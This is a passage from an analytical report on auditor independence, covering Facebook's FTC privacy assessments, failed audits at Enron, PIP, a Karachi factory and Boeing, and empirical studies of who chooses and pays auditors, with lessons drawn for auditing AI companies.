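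PwC left out acquired companies that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. Facebook told the FTC that the order limited the assessment to the practices of Facebook, Inc. In emails released to EPIC (2018), FTC staff objected that PwC's 2015 report did not demonstrate "whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions". In June 2015 they asked that PwC verify this in detail for each company Facebook had bought.

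PwC's response to the FTC's questions shows that it saw itself as working for Facebook. In a letter that Facebook forwarded to the FTC, PwC explained that it was replying to Facebook, "our client", because the FTC had addressed its questions to Facebook. It offered to speak to FTC staff directly. When the FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017, PwC replied with a short letter saying that Facebook's account matched its own report. In the same exchange, Facebook described its privacy programme as one "that we believe is industry leading".

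So the agency read the reports and followed up with questions about acquisitions. None of the questions in the released letters is about app developers, although the original complaint was partly about them. Staff may have raised the subject elsewhere, and they had the power to, since the FTC order required Facebook to keep for five years any document that called its compliance into question and to produce it on request. The agency could also have rejected a weak assessment. Gray points out that in 2017 it accused another company, Upromise, of submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope".

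Outsiders could not fill the gap because they saw only redacted reports. They had to take Facebook's word that the parts missing from the first report were trade secrets that did not affect the findings, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. A favourable report could even protect a company. Gray cites a dissent in another case, in which FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security after an outside assessor had approved it.

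Google's assessments under a similar order had the same weaknesses. Gray found that they tested just seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The first assessment covered a period when the FTC was investigating Google's conduct on Apple's Safari browser, but the public version doesn't mention the case.

Gray's paper is a draft based on public documents with large parts blacked out, so some of what she found missing may be in the redacted parts. She had worked at the FTC and was at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, when the IAPP discussed her findings. But her main distinction, between an assessment of this kind and an audit against criteria set in advance, does not seem to be in dispute. According to the IAPP, PwC appeared to concede it to *The New York Times*. PwC otherwise declined to comment on its report,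 ARN reported in 2018. Facebook said it had since strengthened its protections around outside apps, and Courthouse News noted that PwC's report appeared to support this claim.

### Whether a stricter assessor would have found the harvest

An assessor working in early 2015 would have had little chance of finding this app. Facebook's rules had allowed the collection, and the forbidden sale took place outside Facebook's systems. If a platform had 100,000 apps and an assessor examined 500 at random, each app would have a 0.5% chance of being picked. Concentrating on the apps that took the most data would improve the odds, but the assessor would still have needed a way to find out what a developer did with the data afterwards.

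A strict assessor would have been much more likely to find the underlying weakness: apps could collect information about people who had never installed them. Whether the order prohibited this was open to argument. It required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings, but made an exception when another user who could already see the information initiated the sharing. Facebook could have argued that a person who installed an app had initiated the sharing of their friends' information. But the exception applied only if the sharing stayed within the friends' own settings, and the government later alleged that those settings misled people about what apps could access. An assessor who traced where users' information went, which Gray considers the key part of most privacy audits, would have had to consider whether the order allowed this collection.

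The 2017 assessor had an easier task, because asking Facebook for every known case of a developer misusing data might have been enough to uncover the Cambridge Analytica case, provided Facebook answered honestly. Reporting the case in April 2017 would have been too late to stop the data harvesting, but it would have alerted the FTC about a year before the public scandal.

The documents prove that PwC gave a clean opinion on a period in which Facebook's executives knew of serious misuse of data, and that the FTC's order let the company choose both its assessor and most of the criteria. But this doesn't establish that PwC was lenient with Facebook to keep its business. PwC may not have known about Cambridge Analytica. It may have known and decided that misuse by an outside developer was outside the controls it was testing, or mentioned it in a passage that the public cannot read. An assessor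 paid by the FTC, given the same 61 controls and the same instructions, might well have written the same report.

### What changed in 2019

In July 2019 the US government accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations: misrepresenting how far users could control their data, misrepresenting what Facebook made available to outsiders, and failing to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to deal with the risks. The last allegation is hard to reconcile with PwC's opinion, but no court ruled on it, because Facebook agreed to pay $5bn and accept a stricter order. The settlement took effect in April 2020.

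| | 2012 order | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses; the FTC can refuse | Facebook chooses; the FTC can refuse or remove |
| Evidence | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, without relying mainly on management's word |
| Inside the company | Facebook names employees to run the privacy programme | A privacy committee of independent directors hears from the assessor every quarter |
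| Incidents | No duty to report them | Facebook must report any that compromise the data of 500 or more users |
| Chief executive | No personal duty | Zuckerberg certifies compliance every quarter |

The FTC (2019) said the changes strengthened outside oversight, and that anyone who made a false certification would face civil and criminal penalties. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launching it. The FTC had been able to approve assessors since 2012, and it could now remove them too. The White House accord on AI also calls for board committees.

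The rule on evidence deals with the problem that Gray had described a year earlier. The rule on incidents might have mattered more in the Cambridge Analytica case. If it had been in force in December 2015, Facebook would probably have had to report the misuse to the FTC whether or not its assessor noticed anything. Auditors are bad at finding out what a company already knows, and this rule makes the company report it instead.

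Facebook still chose and hired its own assessor. It selected Protiviti, a consulting firm, with the approval of the FTC and the Justice Department.

### The new assessor's findings

Protiviti was much more critical than PwC had been. Its first report covered October 2020 to April 2021, and Facebook submitted it to the FTC that July. According to the FTC, Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place, but some were more complete and mature than others. It listed gaps and weaknesses across the programme and concluded that "substantial additional work" and investment were needed. The FTC's account of these gaps runs to more than a thousand numbered paragraphs, most of them redacted. Some of the gaps concerned Facebook's oversight of outside developers, the area that had led to the 2019 case.

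An assessor chosen by the company can therefore produce a damaging report. That counts against the simple worry that assessors won't criticise the companies that pay them, but it is only one report, and too much had changed to tell why it differed from earlier ones. Facebook had a new assessor, more detailed requirements and a rule against relying on management's statements. Protiviti also knew that the FTC would read its report closely after a $5bn penalty. The programme was only six months old, so gaps were easier to find and less embarrassing to admit.

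In May 2023 the FTC cited Protiviti's findings when it proposed to tighten the order again. It wanted to stop Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, from making money from data about users under 18, and from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The agency also alleged, based on its own investigation, that Facebook had continued to share data with some apps that people no longer used, and that coding errors in Messenger Kids, a messaging app for under-13s, had let children talk to contacts their parents hadn't approved.

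The proposed ban on launches would give a bad finding an immediate consequence, which PwC's reports lacked. It would also put more pressure on the assessor, because a firm hired by Meta would decide whether Meta could release its products, and Meta would have far more to gain from leniency. The FTC's power to remove the assessor would matter more than it does now.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the FTC's move a "political stunt", JD Supra (2023) reported. Meta also said that the next assessment had already taken more than 200,000 hours of audit work, according to The Dallas Express. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on a two-year-old report that was only the first in a series. That is a fair objection to the claim that Meta's programme was still deficient in 2023, but it does not affect what Protiviti found in 2021.

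Since then, Meta and the FTC have mostly fought over who has the power to change the order. Meta argued that only the federal court that had approved the settlement could do so. In March 2024, a federal appeals court refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta challenged it on constitutional grounds (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025, the FTC decided that it had the authority, subject to a separate appeal (FTC, 2025). In May 2025, the appeals court ruled in that appeal that the judge who had approved the settlement still had jurisdiction over it, and sent Meta's arguments back to him, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In November 2026, more than five years after Protiviti's report, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court, not the FTC, controlled the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight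 Of FTC Settlement*.

In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The lies were about data privacy and other subjects, including the outside investigation of app developers that Facebook commissioned after the scandal. In October a state judge ordered the company to pay New Mexico $25bn over the original harvest, five times the FTC's penalty, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026).

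## Audits that failed in accounting, medical devices, factories and aviation

It is unclear from the public documents why PwC passed Facebook's privacy controls. Failed audits in other industries have ended in bankruptcies and deaths, which gave investigators more reason to look closely and often the power to demand records. Four cases show different weaknesses: the consulting fees Enron paid its auditor, a paperwork-only check of the implant maker PIP, a chain of subcontracted inspectors at a garment factory in Karachi, and a regulator's reliance on Boeing's own staff.

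### Enron and the auditor's other fees

Enron, an energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by dealing with partnerships, some of which its own chief financial officer ran. In one group of these deals, entities called the Raptors promised to compensate Enron if certain investments lost value, so Enron did not report those losses. But the Raptors held little of value except Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

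Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, approved accounts that covered these dealings in a footnote about a page long. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) calls the footnote for 2000 "nearly unintelligible". In November 2001, after press reports, Enron published nine much clearer pages on the same subject. It also cut nearly $600m from the profits it had reported since 1997.

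Enron paid Andersen about $52m in 2000, roughly $25m for auditing and $27m for consulting. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron. Most directors liked this "integrated audit" because they thought auditors who worked with the company every day would understand it better. Andersen had also advised on the partnerships it then audited, billing $5.7m for advice on some of them, so rejecting the accounting would have meant rejecting work that Enron had paid it to help design.

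Some people at Andersen questioned Enron's accounting. One of them, a senior partner named Carl Bass, lost his oversight role in March 2001 because Enron wanted him removed. The month before, an Andersen partner had recorded in an internal email a discussion about whether to keep Enron as a client, and mentioned that the fees could reach $100m a year. Andersen kept Enron as a client, and congressional investigators later released the email.

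Enron's directors told the subcommittee that they had never heard about Andersen's misgivings, but they had done little to find out. The chairman of the audit committee, a former accounting professor, had rarely spoken to Andersen outside formal meetings in more than ten years. When a senator asked whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he said no and added that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

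The subcommittee wanted to ban auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. That would have removed the worst of the conflict, but Andersen would still have had $25m a year in audit fees to lose. The case is also evidence against the idea that large firms are safer because they have more business at stake. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9bn, and Andersen lost the rest because of the scandal. The partners who ran the Enron account had far more to lose than the firm did if Enron left.

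The Supreme Court later overturned Andersen's conviction, but the firm had given up its US licences in 2002 and could not recover, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. Prosecutors had charged it with destroying documents, not with auditing badly. Its collapse left four big accounting firms instead of five, which made it harder for any regulator to close another. If only a handful of firms could audit AI companies competently, a regulator would also find it hard to close one of them.

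Congress then banned most consulting for audit clients and created an oversight board for auditors, and the EU tightened its own rules. But in June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9bn in its accounts probably did not exist. EY, one of the remaining big four, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Limits on consulting do not stop an auditor from skipping a basic check like this. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other firms of public interest.

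### PIP and the gel that nobody counted

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed a certificate to sell its breast implants in the EU. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which issued the certificate. Notified bodies are organisations that member states designate to assess products before sale, and the EU's AI law uses them too. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

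From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel that it made itself. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, and the French medicines agency counted more than 7,500 ruptures, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

TÜV's auditors reviewed PIP's design file and procedures and visited about once a year, with advance notice. PIP's employees hid the home-made gel before each visit. They also deleted purchases of unapproved gel from the company's database but left the records of approved gel intact. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, those records showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors inspected the purchasing department in November of that year.

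An auditor could have exposed the problem without opening an implant, either by comparing the amount of gel with the number of implants or by asking the only approved supplier how much it had delivered. Checks like these are hard to defeat because a company has to falsify several unrelated records and make them agree. An auditor of an AI company could similarly compare the computing power the company has paid for with the training runs it has declared.

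TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it looks in hindsight because PIP bought many raw materials, made several kinds of implant and might have been using up old stock. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. Its main argument was that the law required a notified body to examine a manufacturer's purchases only if there were already signs that the product was faulty.

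The Court of Justice of the European Union had given this last argument some support in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), in which a German patient sought €40,000 from TÜV. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but that they had to take every step necessary to meet their obligations if evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the rules. It also said that the role of notified bodies was to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim compensation.

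The French courts then had to decide whether the missing gel counted as a warning sign. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence decided that it did, and the Cour de cassation agreed. TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit, which made it hard to argue that they had no reason to look. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) adds that the discrepancy called for surprise visits, which would have uncovered the hidden gel. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV at fault, in a separate group of claims.

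| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix appeal court | TÜV was not at fault |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to inspect without notice, but a duty to act on warning signs |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturns the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix appeal court, other claims | TÜV is liable; €3,000 each, provisionally, for 13,456 women |
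| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable for a limited period; provisional payments of €3,000 or €6,000 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upholds the finding of fault from February 2021, but sends the damages to the Lyon appeal court |

The 2023 ruling reopened the damages because the Aix court had contradicted itself. It had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV could not have noticed the missing purchases before November 2004. German courts ruled for TÜV in every PIP case they decided before 2017, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's federal court rejected the patient's claim in 2017.

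In 2021 the Aix court confirmed provisional payments of about €40m. Final awards per victim can be much larger. In a later case the same court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). Liability on this scale could make an auditor more careful, but in 2004 TÜV could not have known whether it would ever have to pay, and the courts took more than a decade to decide.

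The French courts ruled that TÜV had been careless, not that it had favoured PIP to keep its business. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit makers of medical devices without notice at least once every five years and to test samples. Protecting an AI audit against a company as dishonest as PIP would be harder. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. Only the highest could rule out major deception, and they say it is not yet feasible.

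### A safety certificate three weeks before a fire

On 20 August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a labour standard that covers nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. The building had barred windows and only one open exit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, and some workers jumped from the upper floors.

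Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York nonprofit, owned the standard used in this audit, and a related body, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), had accredited RINA, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire*. RINA used a subcontractor, which sent two inspectors to the factory. An accreditation body can review a certifier's procedures and watch some of its audits, but it does not repeat every audit, so the certificate's reliability depended on the work of those two inspectors.

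Under SA8000 a factory pays for its own certification, and SAI received much of its funding from corporations, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. The factory still chose its auditor, but accreditation limited the choice to approved firms.

RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when RINA audited it, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken later show very different conditions. This is plausible for locked doors, since a manager can unlock them for an inspection and lock them again afterwards. It is less convincing for the lack of proper fire exits, which the Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network, a labour-rights group, lists among the factory's hazards.

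Even if RINA is right, buyers in September were relying on a description of the factory as it was in July. Brundage and colleagues want AI audit reports to state the conditions their findings depend on, and want the findings to lapse automatically if those conditions change. That rule would help only if someone was monitoring the conditions.

In 2020 a Karachi court sentenced two men to death for arson, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out. The campaign argues that the certificate made things worse by removing the incentive for the factory's owners and its main customer, the German retailer KiK, to improve safety. That is hard to prove, but a buyer that would otherwise have sent its own inspector could easily have decided that a certificate was enough.

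SAAS began an investigation as soon as it learned that RINA had certified the factory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. Six years later, eight organisations complained about RINA to an Italian government office that mediates disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They alleged that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect or act on abuses, according to the Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018). The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA refused to sign the resulting agreement, which would have led to payments to the families. The evidence against RINA is weaker than the evidence against TÜV, because mediation does not produce a verdict on negligence and much of the published account comes from campaigners.

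### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft's design before US airlines can fly it. The agency does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some employees of manufacturers approve parts of the design on its behalf. At Boeing, the company itself has picked most of these employees since 2009, and it pays them to review its own work. In auditing terms, this is a first-party check with the authority of a regulator.

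Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS could act on one sensor alone, and it kept activating while the pilots tried to pull the nose up.

During development, Boeing increased how far the MCAS software could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time. Key FAA engineers did not know the full extent of the change. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

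The House of Representatives' transportation committee published the findings of an eighteen-month investigation in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

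In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who had authority to act for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Employees with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, many did not feel free to use their authority. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

Government inspectors would not have fully solved the problem either. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, but Boeing still pays the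 salaries of those it selects.

The best argument for letting a manufacturer's employees do certification work for the FAA is that they know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. An AI regulator would be in the same position, because a frontier developer's staff know more about its models than any outsider. The 737 MAX suggests that a regulator can rely on such employees only if it keeps enough experts of its own to notice what they leave out.

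### Product testing and airworthiness

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical goods and other products since 1894. Fire insurers funded it at first, and they lost money if a device UL had passed burned down a building. Manufacturers now choose UL and pay its fees, and its testing business has been a listed company, UL Solutions, since 2024. UL has much the same conflict of interest as Andersen and TÜV had, but it works differently.

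UL tests the product itself. Its engineers might overload a sample circuit breaker to see whether it cuts the power, then compare the result with a published standard for that type of product. After a product passes, UL's inspectors visit the factory without notice, often several times a year, to check that the manufacturer is still making what UL tested, and they can take samples away. An unannounced visit would not have given PIP's employees the time they relied on to hide their gel.

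A manufacturer also has a strong reason to pass the tests. US workplace rules require much electrical equipment to have approval from a laboratory that the federal safety regulator recognises, and many retailers and building inspectors insist on it too. A company that loses UL's mark can lose sales immediately. It can go to another recognised laboratory, but that laboratory will test against similar standards.

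The number of fires UL has prevented is hard to estimate because wiring rules and smoke alarms improved over the same period. Companies have also cheated. In 1980 the parent company of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that its subsidiary had used deceptive practices to get UL approval for circuit breakers, which were by then in millions of American homes. Testing a product directly makes fraud harder, but a manufacturer can still tamper with the samples or the test.

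Aviation has a strong safety record despite the 737 MAX crashes. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Much of this is due to pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, so the record does not prove that certification works well. But aviation does have a quick way to discover mistakes. Independent investigators examine every serious crash and publish the cause, and regulators can ground an aircraft within days. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after it had carried passengers for less than two years, while PIP sold its implants for more than seven years after it began the fraud.

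AI auditors could copy UL's surprise visits and direct testing more easily than its standards. Electrical engineers know how a circuit breaker fails, and next year's breakers will probably fail in the same ways. But Brundage and colleagues, who include an employee of UL Solutions, warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Why scandals are a biased sample

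These four cases are well known because the audits failed, so they cannot show how often audits fail. They are also poor evidence of what causes failure. At Enron, PIP and Ali Enterprises the company paid its auditor, and Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft, but companies pay for most successful audits too. If companies paid for 95% of all audits and this made no difference to quality, four audits picked at random would all be company-paid 81% of the time.

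The Senate subcommittee's report has an example of the same problem. It cites a 1999 study of 200 companies that had published fraudulent accounts. The study found that their audit committees tended to be weak and rarely met. To know whether a weak committee makes fraud more likely, we would also need to know how many honest companies had one.

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge auditors fairly. Anyone who knows that PIP was using the wrong gel will look straight at its gel purchases, but TÜV's auditors could have checked hundreds of other records. A fair test of an auditor would include honest companies with odd-looking records.

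Scandals also reveal only the audit failures that someone discovered. TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system in 2004 and 2007, and issued a new design certificate in 2009. If PIP had gone out of business for an unrelated reason in 2008, its audits up to then might still look sound. Even if known failures are a small share of all audits, the true number of failures could be much higher. Finding the true rate would require rechecking a random sample of audits, including those that nobody has complained about.

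## Experiments and statistics on who picks and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which economists randomly selected which factories could keep choosing their own auditors and rechecked pollution audits that had drawn no complaints. Auditors chosen by the factories falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. That share was four-fifths lower at the other factories, which were audited under a different arrangement. Most other evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from records of past audits, where it is harder to tell cause from coincidence. However, some of these studies separate the effects of changes that the Gujarat experiment made together.

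### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution from the plant's chimneys and waste pipes. The formal safeguards seemed strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

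Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At that price, an auditor could hardly have taken all the samples.

The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved the other 233, picked at random, to a new one with four parts:

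- Choice: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Payment: a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges came without notice to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

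Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Setting the auditors' readings beside the colleges' gives these approximate figures:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (falsely reported as within the limit) | 29% | 5% |

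The 29% may not be typical of the whole state, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system. But the pattern of the false readings is hard to explain as honest error. For dust and soot, auditors under the old system put 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. It seems that auditors who made up a number picked one that would satisfy the client without attracting the regulator's attention. Some of this continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants in that range and the back-checks found 14%.

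In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so dishonest firms were not the whole explanation either. All of these firms held the state's certification, so a body that approved auditors for their qualifications would have approved the ones who were inventing readings.

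About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports gave plants a reason to cut pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

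### Why the experiment cannot say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Most of the effect may have come from random assignment or from the back-checks, or each may work only with the other. Duflo and colleagues lean towards the last explanation. A plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody rechecks the readings. When plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with some risk of a back-check.

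Two findings give clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system, though neither comes from the random draw. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, although the plants were probably getting cleaner. This suggests that a fixed fee, random assignment and back-checks had still left some under-reporting in the first year. But the jump came at the start of a new audit year, so something else may also have changed. Also, auditors who had recently had an unexpected back-check at a plant under the old system then reported more accurately at such plants.

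Higher pay alone probably did little, since an auditor could have pocketed the money or passed it back to the plant. The Gujarat experiment tested payment from an independent fund only in combination with the other three parts, so it does not show that such a fund would work on its own for AI auditors.

The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they called these numbers tentative. They also warned that two years might be too short to reveal problems such as back-checkers colluding with auditors.

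### Changing who chooses the auditor

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors used to appoint the auditors who checked their towns' budgets, but a 2011 law replaced this with a random draw. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the draw began in each town only when the current auditor's term ran out, while the rest of the law took effect at once. Towns that had already switched could therefore be compared with towns still waiting.

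*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that randomly drawn auditors had fewer connections to mayors, and that towns with such auditors had better budget balances and repaid more debt. Much of the improvement came from raising more tax. The effect was largest where the risk of auditor capture had been highest before the reform, as one would expect if letting mayors choose their auditors had been the problem. But it was also larger where auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off, because an auditor with no ties to a town may be less biased but also know less about it.

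The Italian results concern town finances, not the accuracy of audit reports. A strict auditor might push a town to save more than it should, and a better balance would then overstate the benefit.

In *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (2021), Bae, Choi and Kallapur noted that people widely believe that letting companies hire and fire their financial auditors creates a conflict of interest, but that there was little research on it. This can be studied in South Korea, where, under rules in place since 2019, a company chooses its own auditor for six years and the regulator then chooses one for the next three. Kim and Kim link the regulator's choice to better financial reporting, measured mainly by how much companies smooth out their profits from year to year. Some other comparisons of the first two years show no significant difference.

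Korean companies also dispute what such measures mean. Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that the Korean Accounting Association found a fall in discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement, in 2019 and 2020. Companies replied that the new auditors might simply be insisting on the most conventional accounting treatments. Neither side can prove its case from these statistics, because the correct profit figures are unknown. Audit fees also rose sharply. Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reported that by 2021 just over half of listed companies had an auditor chosen by the regulator.

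Investors seem to have trusted the auditors that the regulator assigned under an older Korean rule, which applied to companies whose accounts or auditors had raised doubts. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* covers more than 4,000 company-years from 1994 to 2002. Investors responded more favourably to a profit if an assigned auditor had checked it, but whether the auditor was assigned made no significant difference to how they responded to a loss. That makes sense, since a company is much more likely to pressure its auditor to accept a profit than a loss.

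### Changing who pays

Bond ratings offer a rare case in which the same agency changed who paid it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

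While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. A general improvement in the quality of bonds would have raised Moody's ratings too, so it cannot explain why S&P caught up. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because it could expect a higher fee or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

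*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same change. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became better and earlier predictors of default than the ratings of agencies that investors paid. On this view, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. An issuer that pays for a rating may, for example, share more of its private figures with the agency.

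This is the best evidence here in favour of letting companies pay, because it tests ratings against actual defaults rather than other opinions. But payment by issuers may have made ratings more informative on average and still inflated some of them. There is no obvious reason why better information would raise ratings most where fees are highest, although it could well matter most for companies with weak credit. Duflo and colleagues also cite work by Strobl and Xia, who found that ratings from an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

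Payment had a measurable effect on factory inspections too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing firm carried out between 2004 and 2009. The firm's auditors looked for child labour, illegal working hours, blocked fire exits and other breaches of the labour codes that Western brands impose on their suppliers. Because the firm had visited each factory at least twice, the researchers could compare audits of the same factory.

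Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews at the auditing firm indicated that the decision did not depend on the factory's record. The factory probably had little say over which auditor came, so most of the 8% difference seems to come from who paid the auditor rather than who picked it.

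The make-up of the audit team mattered about as much. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if one member had been to the factory before, possibly because returning auditors had become friendly with its managers or kept looking at the same things. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained auditor had taken. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

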